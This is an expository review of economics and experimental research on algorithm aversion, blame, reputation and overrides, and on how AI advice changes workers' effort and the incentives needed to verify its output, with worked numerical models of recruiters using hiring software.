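The experiment allows a rough check on that last possibility, because another 744 participants played workers, who had no control to lose. They chose whether a manager or the algorithm would decide if they got hired, and 46.7% chose the algorithm, compared with 34.1% of the managers. The gap fits the idea that people dislike giving up their own decisions, but the two groups also had different interests. Workers wanted to be hired whether or not they were the better candidate, and more of them (59.1%) chose an algorithm that ignored gender.

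### Answering for the machine's mistakes

In these experiments, a wrong decision cost participants some money and nothing else. At work, someone may also have to explain it.

The recruiter makes 30 mistakes in 100 applications when she decides alone and would make 20 if she always followed the software. Suppose her manager is equally annoyed by every mistake. She should then follow the software. Now suppose he forgives an honest misjudgment but is twice as annoyed when she let the software mislead her. If one of her own mistakes costs her one unit of blame, deciding alone costs her 30 units and following the software costs her 40. She will decide for herself and make ten more mistakes. In general, she gains from following the machine only if

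(machine's mistakes) × (blame for each) < (her own mistakes) × (blame for each).

With these figures, she stops following the software once the blame for its mistakes is more than one and a half times the blame for her own. She may do this even if she trusts the software completely.

Experts may face this problem more than others, because people expect them to notice when a machine is wrong. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, argue that experience makes workers better at spotting a machine's inaccurate predictions but also more averse to its accurate ones. People learn quickly at first and then more slowly, while aversion is most common among experts, so Allen and Choudhury predicted that workers with moderate experience would do best with an algorithm. They studied corporate IT support staff and found that more experienced workers were more averse to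 the algorithm's advice. These workers felt more accountable for the unintended consequences of accepting wrong advice. Irlenbusch calls this a possibly rational response for people who bear responsibility for a system they don't fully control or understand.

People can also turn to machines to avoid blame, which may be why Hüholt and Szech's participants were more willing to hand moral choices to an AI than to a person. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task that then went badly were punished less if they had delegated it to a machine than if they had delegated it to a person.

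These results are compatible with those for the IT staff, because the two groups used the machine differently. Feier's participants had handed the task over, and onlookers attributed part of the failure to the machine. An expert who reads a recommendation and accepts it has made the decision herself, at least from her employer's point of view. The effect of blame therefore depends on whom others hold responsible, which an employer can influence.

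### Looking like someone who adds nothing

Following a machine can also harm a worker's reputation, even when its advice is right. If she accepts every recommendation, her manager may start to question whether she is worth her salary.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents an economic model of this worry. Workers forecast an uncertain outcome using their own information and an algorithm's. Highly skilled workers have better information than the algorithm and should sometimes override it, while low-skilled workers have worse information and should always follow it. But if everyone behaved this way, overriding the algorithm would be a sign of skill.

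For example, suppose half the workers are highly skilled and override the algorithm in one case out of five, while the others never override it. A manager should then see a 44% chance that a worker who follows the algorithm is highly skilled, and a 100% chance that one who overrides it is. A low-skilled worker can therefore appear highly skilled, at least until the outcome is known, by overriding an algorithm that she knows is better than she is. In Weitzner's model, low-skilled workers do this, and their forecasts get worse.

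The workers in the model care about their reputation for skill. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested whether people behave similarly when nothing depends on what the observer thinks. He recruited 220 Americans to classify 50 blurred images of things such as a bear or a bicycle into 16 categories. In each round, participants chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. One round, drawn at random, paid $5 if the final answer was correct.

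Everyone then joined a one- or two-minute video call with Almog to hear whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew from the start that he would also tell them how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with the average participant. They would probably never see him again, and he would not reward or penalize them for their use of the AI.

Participants who expected this review switched to the AI's answer less often than the other group did. The rate fell by 4.5 percentage points from 44% across all rounds, and by 6.9 points from 79% in rounds where they and the AI disagreed. Their final accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% in the other group. Almog roughly calculates that the answers they held on to were right only about a quarter of the time. More of them also said they felt uncomfortable about the call, 42 people compared with 27. They did not spend noticeably longer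 on their answers, so they weren't replacing the AI's help with more work.

Because participants were randomly assigned, it is fairly clear that the prospect of a review caused the drop. It is less clear what they feared the observer would think. They may have worried about seeming lazy, incapable or just unusual. Almog expects the effect to be stronger among colleagues, whose opinion matters more than a stranger's. That is plausible, but in an office where everyone uses AI, people might be embarrassed to ignore it. In an exploratory comparison, the prospect of a review affected only non-white participants. If that result holds in larger samples, the same monitoring policy could lower some employees' performance and leave others' unchanged.

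### What people do with the right to override

Laboratory experiments can separate these motives, but they usually leave out a good reason for overriding a machine, which is that the person has information the machine lacks. A recruiter may have heard, for example, that an applicant's last employer closed down. She may also want something the machine doesn't take into account, such as a team with a mix of skills.

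The results of overrides give some indication of why people make them. If a person overrode the machine because she had information it lacked, her choices should turn out better by the measure the machine was built to predict. If she was pursuing another goal, they should turn out better by some other measure. If they turn out no better by any measure, she probably made a mistake, but this inference is the least certain of the three because researchers can only check the goals for which they have data.

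*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of test to a city department that inspects restaurants. The researchers gave inspectors lists of restaurants where violations seemed most likely. One algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other used machine learning on past violations and Yelp reviews, and in theory it made inspections about 40% more efficient. Both algorithms, even the simple one, predicted violations much better than the inspectors did.

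Little of this improvement reached the actual inspections. Inspectors followed the recommendations only about half the time, according to Dargnies and colleagues. They overrode them partly to serve the department's other aims, but Kim and colleagues found that the overrides did not substantially advance those aims either.

A study by Hoffman and colleagues found a similar result among managers hiring for low-skilled service jobs. It covered about 300,000 workers at 15 companies, according to Government Executive's *Algorithms Make Better Hiring Decisions Than Humans* (2015). The workers stayed 99 days on average, and those hired with the help of an algorithm's score from an online test stayed 15% longer. Managers could still hire someone with a lower score, and the more they did so, the worse their hires were.

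The researchers checked whether the exceptions made up for leaving sooner by working better while they stayed. Danielle Li, one of the researchers, told Carrier Management (2015) that the exceptions did no better and in some cases did worse. Error or bias is therefore the most likely explanation, though a manager may have valued something that company records don't capture.

Some people are much better than others at overriding an algorithm, which an average can hide. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who see an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants on bail. Nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released, just as nobody can see what a biopsy would have found in the patients the doctor sends home without one. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to deal with this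 gap. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Those few judges apparently had useful information or used it better. Abolishing overrides would prevent most judges from making worse decisions than the machine, but it would also prevent these few from improving on it, so a court would do better to find out whose overrides help. Loan evaluators also sometimes improve on a machine. In a study by Wang and colleagues that Irlenbusch includes, they corrected bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information with which to question the advice.

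People sometimes reject a more accurate algorithm because doing so serves another goal. In *Gender Representation and the Adoption of Hiring Algorithms* (2023), about 400 managers and executives evaluated hiring algorithms for a firm. Most of the algorithms would have improved performance considerably, but participants rarely recommended adopting them. They were about half as likely to recommend an algorithm if it reduced the number of women hired. These managers had weighed an effect that the performance figures leave out, and a researcher who looked only at performance would mistake this for algorithm aversion.

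Workers may also reject an algorithm's advice because their interests conflict with their employer's. Irlenbusch cites Kawaguchi's 2021 study of retail workers who received an algorithm's advice about products and could fail to follow it for this reason. For example, a worker might avoid stocking a popular drink because he would have to refill the shelf more often. Although the firm would see this as wasting good advice, it serves his own interests, so proof that the algorithm raises sales would not change his mind.

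### What makes people let go

Letting people make limited changes is the best-tested remedy for their reluctance to give up control. Dietvorst and colleagues checked whether the effect lasts after people see their results. In their third experiment, 818 participants made ten forecasts. Some had to use the model's figures unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could adjust them freely. All then saw how well they had done and chose a method for ten more forecasts.

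Of the participants who had been free to change the model's figures, with or without limits, 30% now let the model decide alone, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its figures. Having had control apparently made people more willing to give it up. But participants in the forced group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no evidence of how much worse than the model they would have done, and this may explain part of the difference.

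Forecasts were more accurate when people could make only limited changes to the model's forecasts. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2). Those who chose to adjust it freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts by 24.5. People chose their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways, but participants who were offered the limited option also did better overall than those offered the free one, whether or not they used it. Participants were equally satisfied with both options. A tight limit would be a poor idea for the 10% of judges who improve on the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues also acknowledge that it may reduce accuracy when people have important information that the model lacks.

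Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2026) in which people estimated prices with advice from an algorithm. They relied more on the advice when they earned more for better estimates, or competed for a prize, than when they received a fixed sum. Under fixed pay, they also used the algorithm more if the researchers described it as "human-augmented". People on performance pay stand to earn less if they ignore good advice, whether they ignore it out of pride or to avoid work such as refilling a shelf.

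Paying people for accuracy can't be a complete remedy, because people still kept control in experiments that did so. The managers studied by Dargnies and colleagues had £2 at stake, and Almog's participants had $5. In an earlier experiment, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, varied how much money people gained or lost by handing control to an algorithm. People who were told how well the algorithm performed were more willing to rely on it, even when this cost them extra, but they still used it too little.

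Sharing responsibility is the obvious remedy for fear of blame, but there is less evidence for it. The closest example is a study by Grimon and Mills of child protection workers, who decide whether a report about a family calls for an investigator's visit. As Almog describes it, managers encouraged the workers to consult an algorithm together in team meetings. In training, the workers also learned that the algorithm used only the family's background and not the details of the call, which they knew. In this case, the workers and the algorithm did achieve gains together. Almog suggests that using the tool openly as a group removed the stigma of relying on it. That may be right, but the training could also explain the gains, and nobody has yet tested the two separately.

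An employer who takes on some of the blame for a machine's mistakes can also take on too much, which gives workers a reason to follow a machine that does worse than they do. If the recruiter's manager blames her equally for the software's mistakes and her own, she has reason to follow whichever of them makes fewer. If he blames her only a quarter as much for the software's mistakes, she is safer following it even if it makes 60 mistakes in 100 applications and she would make 30. The software's 60 mistakes would bring her only as much blame as 15 of her own.

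## How sharing a decision with a machine changes human effort

The recruiter's accuracy, which we have treated as fixed so far, depends on how carefully she reads, and careful reading is tiring. If the software will catch what she misses by skipping a cover letter, she has less reason to read it.

Economists studied a human version of this problem long before employers had such software. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who has the right to decide but no time to study the question will usually approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes. This gives the subordinate real authority, and so a good reason to inform himself. If the manager studies every question herself, she will overrule him more often, and he will put less work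 into his proposals. A manager can therefore benefit from being too busy to interfere, though she will approve some proposals she would have rejected had she studied them.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the well-informed manager with a machine. A manager's limited time protects her subordinates' initiative, even if she doesn't intend it to. A machine has no such limit, so an employer who wants to protect initiative must do so deliberately, by leaving the decision to the worker or using a weaker machine.

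### A model of effort and authority

Suppose a company has a vacancy and many applicants. The company is the principal, which sets the rules and wants a result, and the recruiter is the agent, who works for it. (Athey and colleagues write about projects in general, which here are applicants.) The best applicant for the company would bring it a benefit of *B*. The recruiter prefers another, perhaps because he would be easy to work with, and he would bring her a benefit of *b*. Some of the others would be so bad for both the company and the recruiter that neither would choose an applicant blindly. Leaving the post empty is worth zero to both.

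The recruiter's and the company's interests partly overlap. The recruiter's favourite applicant brings the company α*B*, and the company's favourite brings the recruiter β*b*. The congruence parameters α and β are above 0 and at most 1. If α is 0.9, for example, the recruiter's favourite is 90% as good for the company as its own favourite.

At first, nobody knows which applicant is which. The recruiter chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that she identifies them, at a cost *g*(*e*) that rises ever more steeply. The machine does so with probability *E*, its capability, at no extra cost, and everyone knows *E*. The company first gives decision authority to either the recruiter or the machine. The recruiter then chooses her effort, the one without authority reports what it has found, and the one with authority picks an applicant.

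If the recruiter has authority, she picks her favourite when she knows who it is, and otherwise accepts the machine's recommendation if it has one:

company's payoff = *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

recruiter's payoff = *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*)

If the machine has authority, it picks the company's favourite when it can, and the recruiter's recommendation counts only when it can't:

company's payoff = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

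recruiter's payoff = *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

The recruiter works harder until a little more effort would cost her as much as it would bring her. Write *g*′(*e*) for the cost of that little extra. When the machine has authority, her knowledge matters only if the machine has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. She then gets *b* instead of nothing, so her effort satisfies

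*g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b*.

When she has authority, her knowledge is also useful if the machine has found something, because she can replace its choice, worth β*b* to her, with her own, worth *b*. This adds *E*(1 − β)*b* to what she gains from knowing, and her effort satisfies

*g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*β)*b*.

A better machine lowers the right-hand side of both conditions, and with it her effort, because she is more likely to get an acceptable result without doing anything. Her effort is lower when the machine decides than when she does, because some of what she learns then goes unused. The exception is β = 1, when she likes the machine's choice as much as her own. The two conditions are then identical, so having the right to decide doesn't increase her effort.

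### Why a useful machine can leave the employer worse off

Let *B* = 1, *b* = 0.8, α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, and let the cost of effort be *g*(*e*) = *e*²/2, so that *g*′(*e*) = *e*. The machine finds the best applicant half the time (*E* = 0.5).

| Arrangement | Recruiter's effort | Company's payoff | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Machine advises, recruiter decides | 0.48 | 0.692 | 0.435 |
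| Machine decides | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The company does best without the machine, even though the machine is free and always recommends the applicant the company would want. If the recruiter had kept her effort at 0.80, the machine's advice would have raised the company's payoff by 0.10, because it would have found someone in half of the cases she missed. But she reduces her effort by 0.32. Each unit of effort is worth 0.4 to the company, since her choice brings it 0.9 and relying on the machine brings an average of 0.5. The company therefore loses 0.128, which is more than the 0.10 it gains from the advice. The recruiter is better off, because she does much less work and still gets a colleague she likes fairly well.

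A near-perfect machine reverses this result, because her effort then has little left to add.

| Machine's capability *E* | Company's payoff if the recruiter decides | Company's payoff if the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 0.3 | 0.665 | 0.653 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.680 |
| 0.7 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

With these numbers, the company should leave the machine switched off unless its capability exceeds about 0.59. Above that, it should use the machine as an adviser, and once capability passes 0.8, it should let the machine decide. In general, the machine should always decide if *E* is at least α, because its average result is then at least as good for the company as the recruiter's favourite. If *E* is below α, the machine should decide only if

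(1 − *E*) / (1 − *E*/α) ≥ (effort when the recruiter decides) / (effort when the machine decides).

In the example with *E* = 0.5, the left side is 1.125 and the right side is 1.2, so the recruiter should decide. (The working paper's simplified version of this condition, which ends in αβ ≤ 1, appears to have the effort ratio upside down.)

Athey and colleagues prove that the company always gains from a better machine if α is low enough, or if the recruiter's effort responds weakly enough to the machine's capability. But even when the company and recruiter agree closely, with α at 1, a better machine can reduce effort so much that the company is worse off.

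In the model, the recruiter knows how capable the machine is, but her effort really depends on how capable she thinks it is. Suppose she has authority and the true *E* is 0.5. If she believes it is 0.7, her effort falls to 0.35 and the company's payoff to 0.641. If she believes it is 0.2, her effort is 0.67 and the company gets 0.769, more than it would get without the machine. Her low opinion of the machine helps the company because she still takes its advice when she has found nothing herself. If she also ignored its advice, as many people did in experiments on algorithm aversion, the company would lose most of this benefit. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) is mainly about how such mistaken beliefs determine whether a more capable machine improves joint performance.

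Athey and colleagues sort machines by who should decide and by whether the employer wants a better machine.

| Who decides | Employer wants a better machine | Employer prefers a worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Worker | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is so capable that the employer lets it decide and tries to improve it until the worker is unnecessary. Augmentation AI is weaker and advises a worker who largely shares the employer's aims and whose effort barely depends on the machine. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives the example of software that ranks loan or job applications but leaves the decision to staff. Unreliable AI makes the decision because the worker's aims differ too much from the employer's, but the employer keeps it worse than it could be so that the worker is ready to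 step in when the AI finds nothing. With antagonistic AI, the worker decides, and works harder because she dislikes what the machine would choose.

In the worked example, a deliberately unreliable machine is never the best choice. The company's payoff first falls and then rises as the machine improves, so the company should use either the best machine it can get or none. A deliberately unreliable machine makes sense only if workers stay alert while the machine is weak and then lose interest fairly suddenly as it improves. This is possible in the model, but nothing in the model is a reason to expect it.

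### A field test with recruiters

The closest field test is Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which 181 freelance recruiters reviewed 44 résumés each and chose whom to interview for a software engineering job. They had to judge applicants only on their mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua paid them their usual rates, which averaged $40.25 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He built the résumés from the records of people who had taken an OECD skills test, so he knew how good at mathematics each applicant was.

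Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no AI, and the other three each received recommendations from a different AI. One AI was right almost every time, one about 85% of the time and one about 75% of the time, and each group's instructions stated its AI's accuracy. Everyone judged four résumés alone and eight more in the assigned condition, with feedback after each. The main results come from the last 32 résumés, which recruiters judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For each AI group, the table shows the average for recruiters without AI plus his estimate of that AI's effect.

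| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per résumé | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none to follow | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

The score out of ten also reflects how confident recruiters were. Confidence raises the score for a correct decision and lowers it for a mistake.

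Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent much longer on each résumé than those whose AI was 85% accurate. Dell'Acqua describes recruiters with the better AI as "falling asleep at the wheel", but they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The unusual group was the one with the weaker AI, which took ten seconds longer than the others. This fits only part of the model by Athey and colleagues. Effort fell as the AI's accuracy rose from 75% to 85%, but the model also implies that effort should be highest with no machine.

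It is also unclear how the recruiters used the extra ten seconds. They had to click to open each part of a résumé, and every group clicked about eight times per résumé, with differences small enough to be due to chance. The recruiters with the weaker AI may have spent the time comparing its assessment with their own, which recruiters without an AI didn't have to do.

The results for accuracy are weaker. The gap in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups was one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the two AIs were equally helpful. On the ten-point score, the group with the weaker AI scored 0.21 higher, a borderline result (*p* = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on what the analysis adjusted for).

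Dell'Acqua also reports that experienced recruiters drove the effect. Those with a lot of experience gained 0.29 points from the weaker AI, compared with 0.12 for the others, but the margin of error on the smaller figure is larger than the difference between the two. The paper reports that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker AI, but this AI raised scores by 0.30 points in both the first and the second half of the 32 résumés, so any learning must have taken place during the practice rounds.

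### What the recruiter experiment can support

Summaries of the experiment often overstate its results. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls them "clear and striking". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or no AI. The estimates don't support the comparison with no AI, since recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than those without any.

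Collins objects that the comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, removing the recruiters. The better AI would have made 85% of decisions correctly alone, but recruiters using it got only 74% right. They overrode it in about a quarter of their decisions, and judging by these figures, fewer than a third of those overrides were right. Collins therefore thinks the recruiters should have deferred to the AI more often.

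This is a strong objection for tasks like this one, where the recruiters apparently knew little that the AI didn't. It also exposes a weakness in Dell'Acqua's own model, which assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always reaches the right decision. In the model, decisions are therefore perfect when the machine is useless, because the recruiter checks everything, and when it is perfect, because she needn't check anything. Mistakes happen only with machines in between, and distrust of the machine never does harm. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification, but real recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, so more effort would have helped them far less than the model assumes. The objection is weaker where a worker can find out things that the machine can't, or where applicants have learned to write résumés that fool the software.

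Collins also points out that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". He suspects these words mattered more than the accuracy percentages. The practice rounds could hardly have corrected a wrong impression, because in eight résumés the better AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the weaker one 2. If Collins is right, the experiment still shows that people's beliefs about a machine affect how long they spend on the work, as the theory requires. But an employer could then keep its staff alert by describing a good AI more modestly, and would have no reason to buy a worse one.

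He doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear in a new experiment, because the two AIs were so similar and the *p*-value was so close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. He is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort, which seems right because the difference in time was large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

The recruiter experiment found no clear drop in effort when people gained a good machine, but *Willingness to work as a predictor of human-agent team success* (Gurney, Pynadath and Miller, 2025) did find one, in a different kind of task. Participants turned two on-screen dials to find the setting with the highest score. They could try as many settings as they liked and earned a bonus for better ones. They did this twice alone, then twice with an AI that controlled one of the dials. The 397 participants made fewer attempts on each successive task, but only the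 drop when the AI joined was statistically significant. The average score was also lower with the AI.

Everyone worked alone first, so boredom may explain some of the drop in attempts after the AI joined. Participants then controlled only half of the search, which made an extra attempt less useful even to someone trying hard. People who made more attempts alone also tended to make more with the AI, so some of the apparent response to the machine may just reflect how hard each person works in general.

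### Choosing whether to check

In the model by Athey and colleagues, effort means finding something out for oneself. Much current software instead produces a complete answer, and the worker decides how closely to check it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. Doing or checking the task takes up her own time, while her employer cares more about mistakes than she does.

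Their illustrative numbers show how a better AI can lead to worse work. A worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A success is worth 14 more than a failure to her, and 26 more to her employer. Suppose doing a task herself takes time and trouble that she values at 1, and she is so bad at spotting the AI's mistakes that checking is pointless. If she hands the task over, her chance of success falls by 10 percentage points, so she loses 1.4 on average and saves 1. She therefore does the work herself. If the AI improves to 70%, she loses only 0.7 by handing the task over and still saves 1, so she hands it over, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

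She has correctly worked out what is best for her, and is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI. If the AI had improved to 80%, her employer would have gained too, so her employer is harmed only while the AI is worse than she is but good enough to be tempting.

Her behaviour changes suddenly. Each task she hands over brings her the same gain or loss, so she hands over either all of them or none, and a tiny improvement in the AI can move her from none to all. Such an abrupt loss of effort would make a deliberately mediocre machine worthwhile. Huang and colleagues find that the switch becomes gradual if handing over more work becomes increasingly burdensome for her, which may be more realistic.

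People who are good at spotting errors hand the task to the AI, check the result and redo it when they find a mistake, so both they and their employer can gain. In this model, AI widens the gap between workers who can check well and workers who can't, including some who were excellent at doing the task themselves.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model to data with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician took 173 seconds per case and got every diagnosis right in 45% of cases. With the AI's help, the clinician took 117 seconds per case and got every diagnosis right in 39%. The AI alone got every diagnosis right in 37%. This looks like the trade-off in the model, but the clinician's accuracy fell by only two cases, from 17 correct to 15, and Huang and colleagues don't present the example as a test.

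### Paying people to check

Paying people for accuracy, the obvious solution, becomes expensive when the machine is rarely wrong. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

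Suppose the recruiter's effort *e* is the probability that she catches an error by the AI, and this effort costs her *e*²/2. Her employer can't observe her effort, so it pays her a bonus *R* for each correct final answer. Checking changes the answer only if the AI has made an error, which happens with probability *p*. She therefore chooses *e* = *pR*. If the employer wants her to catch half of the errors, the bonus has to be 0.5/*p*.

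| AI's error rate | Bonus per correct answer | Average pay per application | Average pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| 2% | 25 | 24.75 | 2,475 |

The effort costs her only 0.125 per application in either case. Most of the money pays for answers the AI would have got right without her. Paying only for a random sample of answers has the same problem, since the AI gets most of those right too. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of her answers and can't fall below zero, the amount needed grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. More complex bonus schemes may slow this growth but can't stop it.

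An employer may not need to resolve this paradox, because it also has less reason to want checking when errors are rare. If a mistake costs it 100, it should pay for checking at an error rate of 20% and let the checking lapse at 2%. The paradox matters for mistakes that are both rare and extremely harmful, such as a missed tumour.

For such cases, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. On a small share of tasks, the employer deliberately shows the worker a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus if she corrects it. If 5% of the applications contain a planted error and each correction earns 10, the recruiter again catches half of the errors, but her average pay stays at 0.25 per application however good the AI becomes. She can't tell which answers are planted, so she has to check them all. The scheme's main practical weakness is that it fails if planted errors look different from real ones.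 An employer can reuse the AI's past mistakes, but a very good AI will have made few.

Bastani and Cachon's research also suggests that people can check an AI less if it is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. They can concentrate on the tasks where it is weak, which makes it easier to supervise than an AI that fails rarely and at random.

AI can also raise what a firm must pay for careful work by making careless work easier. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model a firm that sees only whether a result is good. Suppose careful work costs a worker 3 in effort and always produces a good result, worth 8 to the firm. Careless work costs her 1 and produces a good result half of the time. To get careful work, the firm has to pay 4 for each good result, which leaves her with 1 and the firm with 4. If the firm settled for careless work, it could pay her just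 enough to cover her effort and would keep 3 on average.

Now AI lowers the cost of careful work to 2.8 and the cost of careless work to 0.4. Careless work has become more tempting, so the firm would have to pay 4.8 for careful work and would keep only 3.2. It does better to accept careless work and pay 0.4, which leaves a profit of 3.6. Although both kinds of work have become easier, the firm's profit has fallen from 4 and the worker's gain has fallen from 1 to 0. The firm may be unable to prevent this by refusing to buy the AI, because workers can start using it on their own.

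This result depends on AI saving more effort on careless work than on careful work. Fahn and colleagues base that assumption on studies in which AI made acceptable results much easier to achieve but excellent ones only slightly easier. An AI that mainly helped people find mistakes could instead reduce the extra effort that careful work takes, which would make careful work cheaper for the firm to obtain.

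## Working harder to keep a distrusted machine from deciding

A good machine reduces the recruiter's effort partly because she finds its choice acceptable. In the last section's example, that choice was worth 80% as much to her as her own. Athey and colleagues also consider a machine that would often pick someone she likes much less. Finding nobody herself then leaves her worse off, so she searches harder. They call this antagonistic AI and show that an employer can gain by deliberately choosing it.

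### Adding bias to the model

The machine still identifies the applicants with probability *E*, but it now recommends the company's favourite only with probability μ (mu). With probability 1 − μ, which Athey and colleagues call its bias, it recommends another applicant, who brings the company ᾱ*B* and the recruiter β̄*b*. They assume that ᾱ is at most α, so this applicant is no better for the company than the recruiter's favourite, and that β̄ is at most β, so the applicant is no better for the recruiter than the company's favourite.

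Let *m* = μ + (1 − μ)ᾱ be the average value of a recommendation to the company, as a share of *B*, and let *n* = μβ + (1 − μ)β̄ be its average value to the recruiter, as a share of *b*. If the recruiter has decision authority, the payoffs are

company's payoff = *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EmB*

recruiter's payoff = *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Enb* − *g*(*e*)

and she works until

*g*′(*e*) = (1 − *En*)*b*.

More bias lowers *n* whenever β̄ is below β. This raises the right-hand side, and her effort with it.

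If the machine has authority, her payoff is *Enb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*), and she works until

*g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b*.

This is the same condition as without bias, because her findings still count only when the machine has found nobody. Bias makes her worse off, but she can't avoid it by working harder.

In the example, *B* = 1, *b* = 0.8, α = 0.9, β = 0.8, *E* = 0.5 and the cost of effort is *e*²/2. Suppose the machine always recommends the unwelcome applicant (μ = 0), who is worth 0.9 to the company and only 0.1*b* to the recruiter. If she decides, her effort is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.76, and the company gets 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.792.

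| Arrangement | Recruiter's effort | Company's payoff | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Unbiased machine advises | 0.48 | 0.692 | 0.435 |
| Unbiased machine decides | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Antagonistic machine advises | 0.76 | 0.792 | 0.329 |
| Antagonistic machine decides | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

With a machine of this capability, the antagonistic adviser is the best arrangement for the company. Compared with using an unbiased adviser, the company loses 0.026 because the recommendations are slightly worse for it, but gains 0.126 because the recruiter does much more of the finding herself. An unbiased machine would need a capability of about 0.74 instead of 0.5 to do as well.

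The recruiter works harder than she would with a machine whose choices she likes, but still slightly less than she would without any machine. If she finds nobody, she can turn down the machine's recommendation and leave the post empty, as it would be without a machine, so her effort can't rise above 0.80. It could rise higher only if the machine's choice took effect whenever she had no alternative to offer, and if that choice were worse for her than an empty post. The company gains because she works almost as hard as she would without the machine, and the machine fills half of the posts she would have left empty.

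### When the bias also hurts the employer

The example favours the company because the applicant the recruiter dislikes is nearly as good for the company as its favourite. The company's gain shrinks as that applicant becomes worse for it, but the recruiter's effort stays at 0.76 because she cares only about his value to her.

| Value of the unwelcome applicant to the company (ᾱ) | Company's payoff |
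|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.792 |
| 0.6 | 0.756 |
| 0.3 | 0.720 |
| 0 | 0.684 |

At 0.3, the company does no better than it would without a machine. Below about 0.07, it does worse than with the unbiased adviser.

With this cost of effort, a small amount of bias raises the company's payoff if

(β − β̄)*b*(α − *E*) > (1 − *e*)(1 − ᾱ),

where *e* is the recruiter's effort with the unbiased adviser. The left side reflects how much extra effort the bias provokes and how much that effort is worth to the company. The right side reflects how often the company has to fall back on the machine and how much it then loses. (A footnote in the working paper has a slightly different right-hand side, which agrees with this one when α and β both equal 1.) In the example, 0.224 is comfortably above 0.052.

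A little bias can be worse for the company than none or a lot. If ᾱ is 0.3, a machine that is biased a fifth of the time brings the company 0.682, compared with 0.692 from an unbiased machine and 0.720 from a fully biased one. As bias increases, the machine becomes a poorer substitute for the recruiter, so her extra effort is worth more. She therefore works harder, and the company falls back on the machine less often. With these assumptions, the company should choose either full bias or none.

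The recruiter's extra effort helps the company only if α is greater than *Em*, that is, if her favourite is worth more to the company than relying on the machine. Stanford HAI describes a hiring manager who prefers people who look like him. A fair machine antagonizes him, so he reads every application to find arguments for hiring the applicant he favours. He works harder, but his employer gets more of the bias it wanted to remove from its hiring. If the machine could overrule him, Athey warns, the company would have an unmotivated manager instead.

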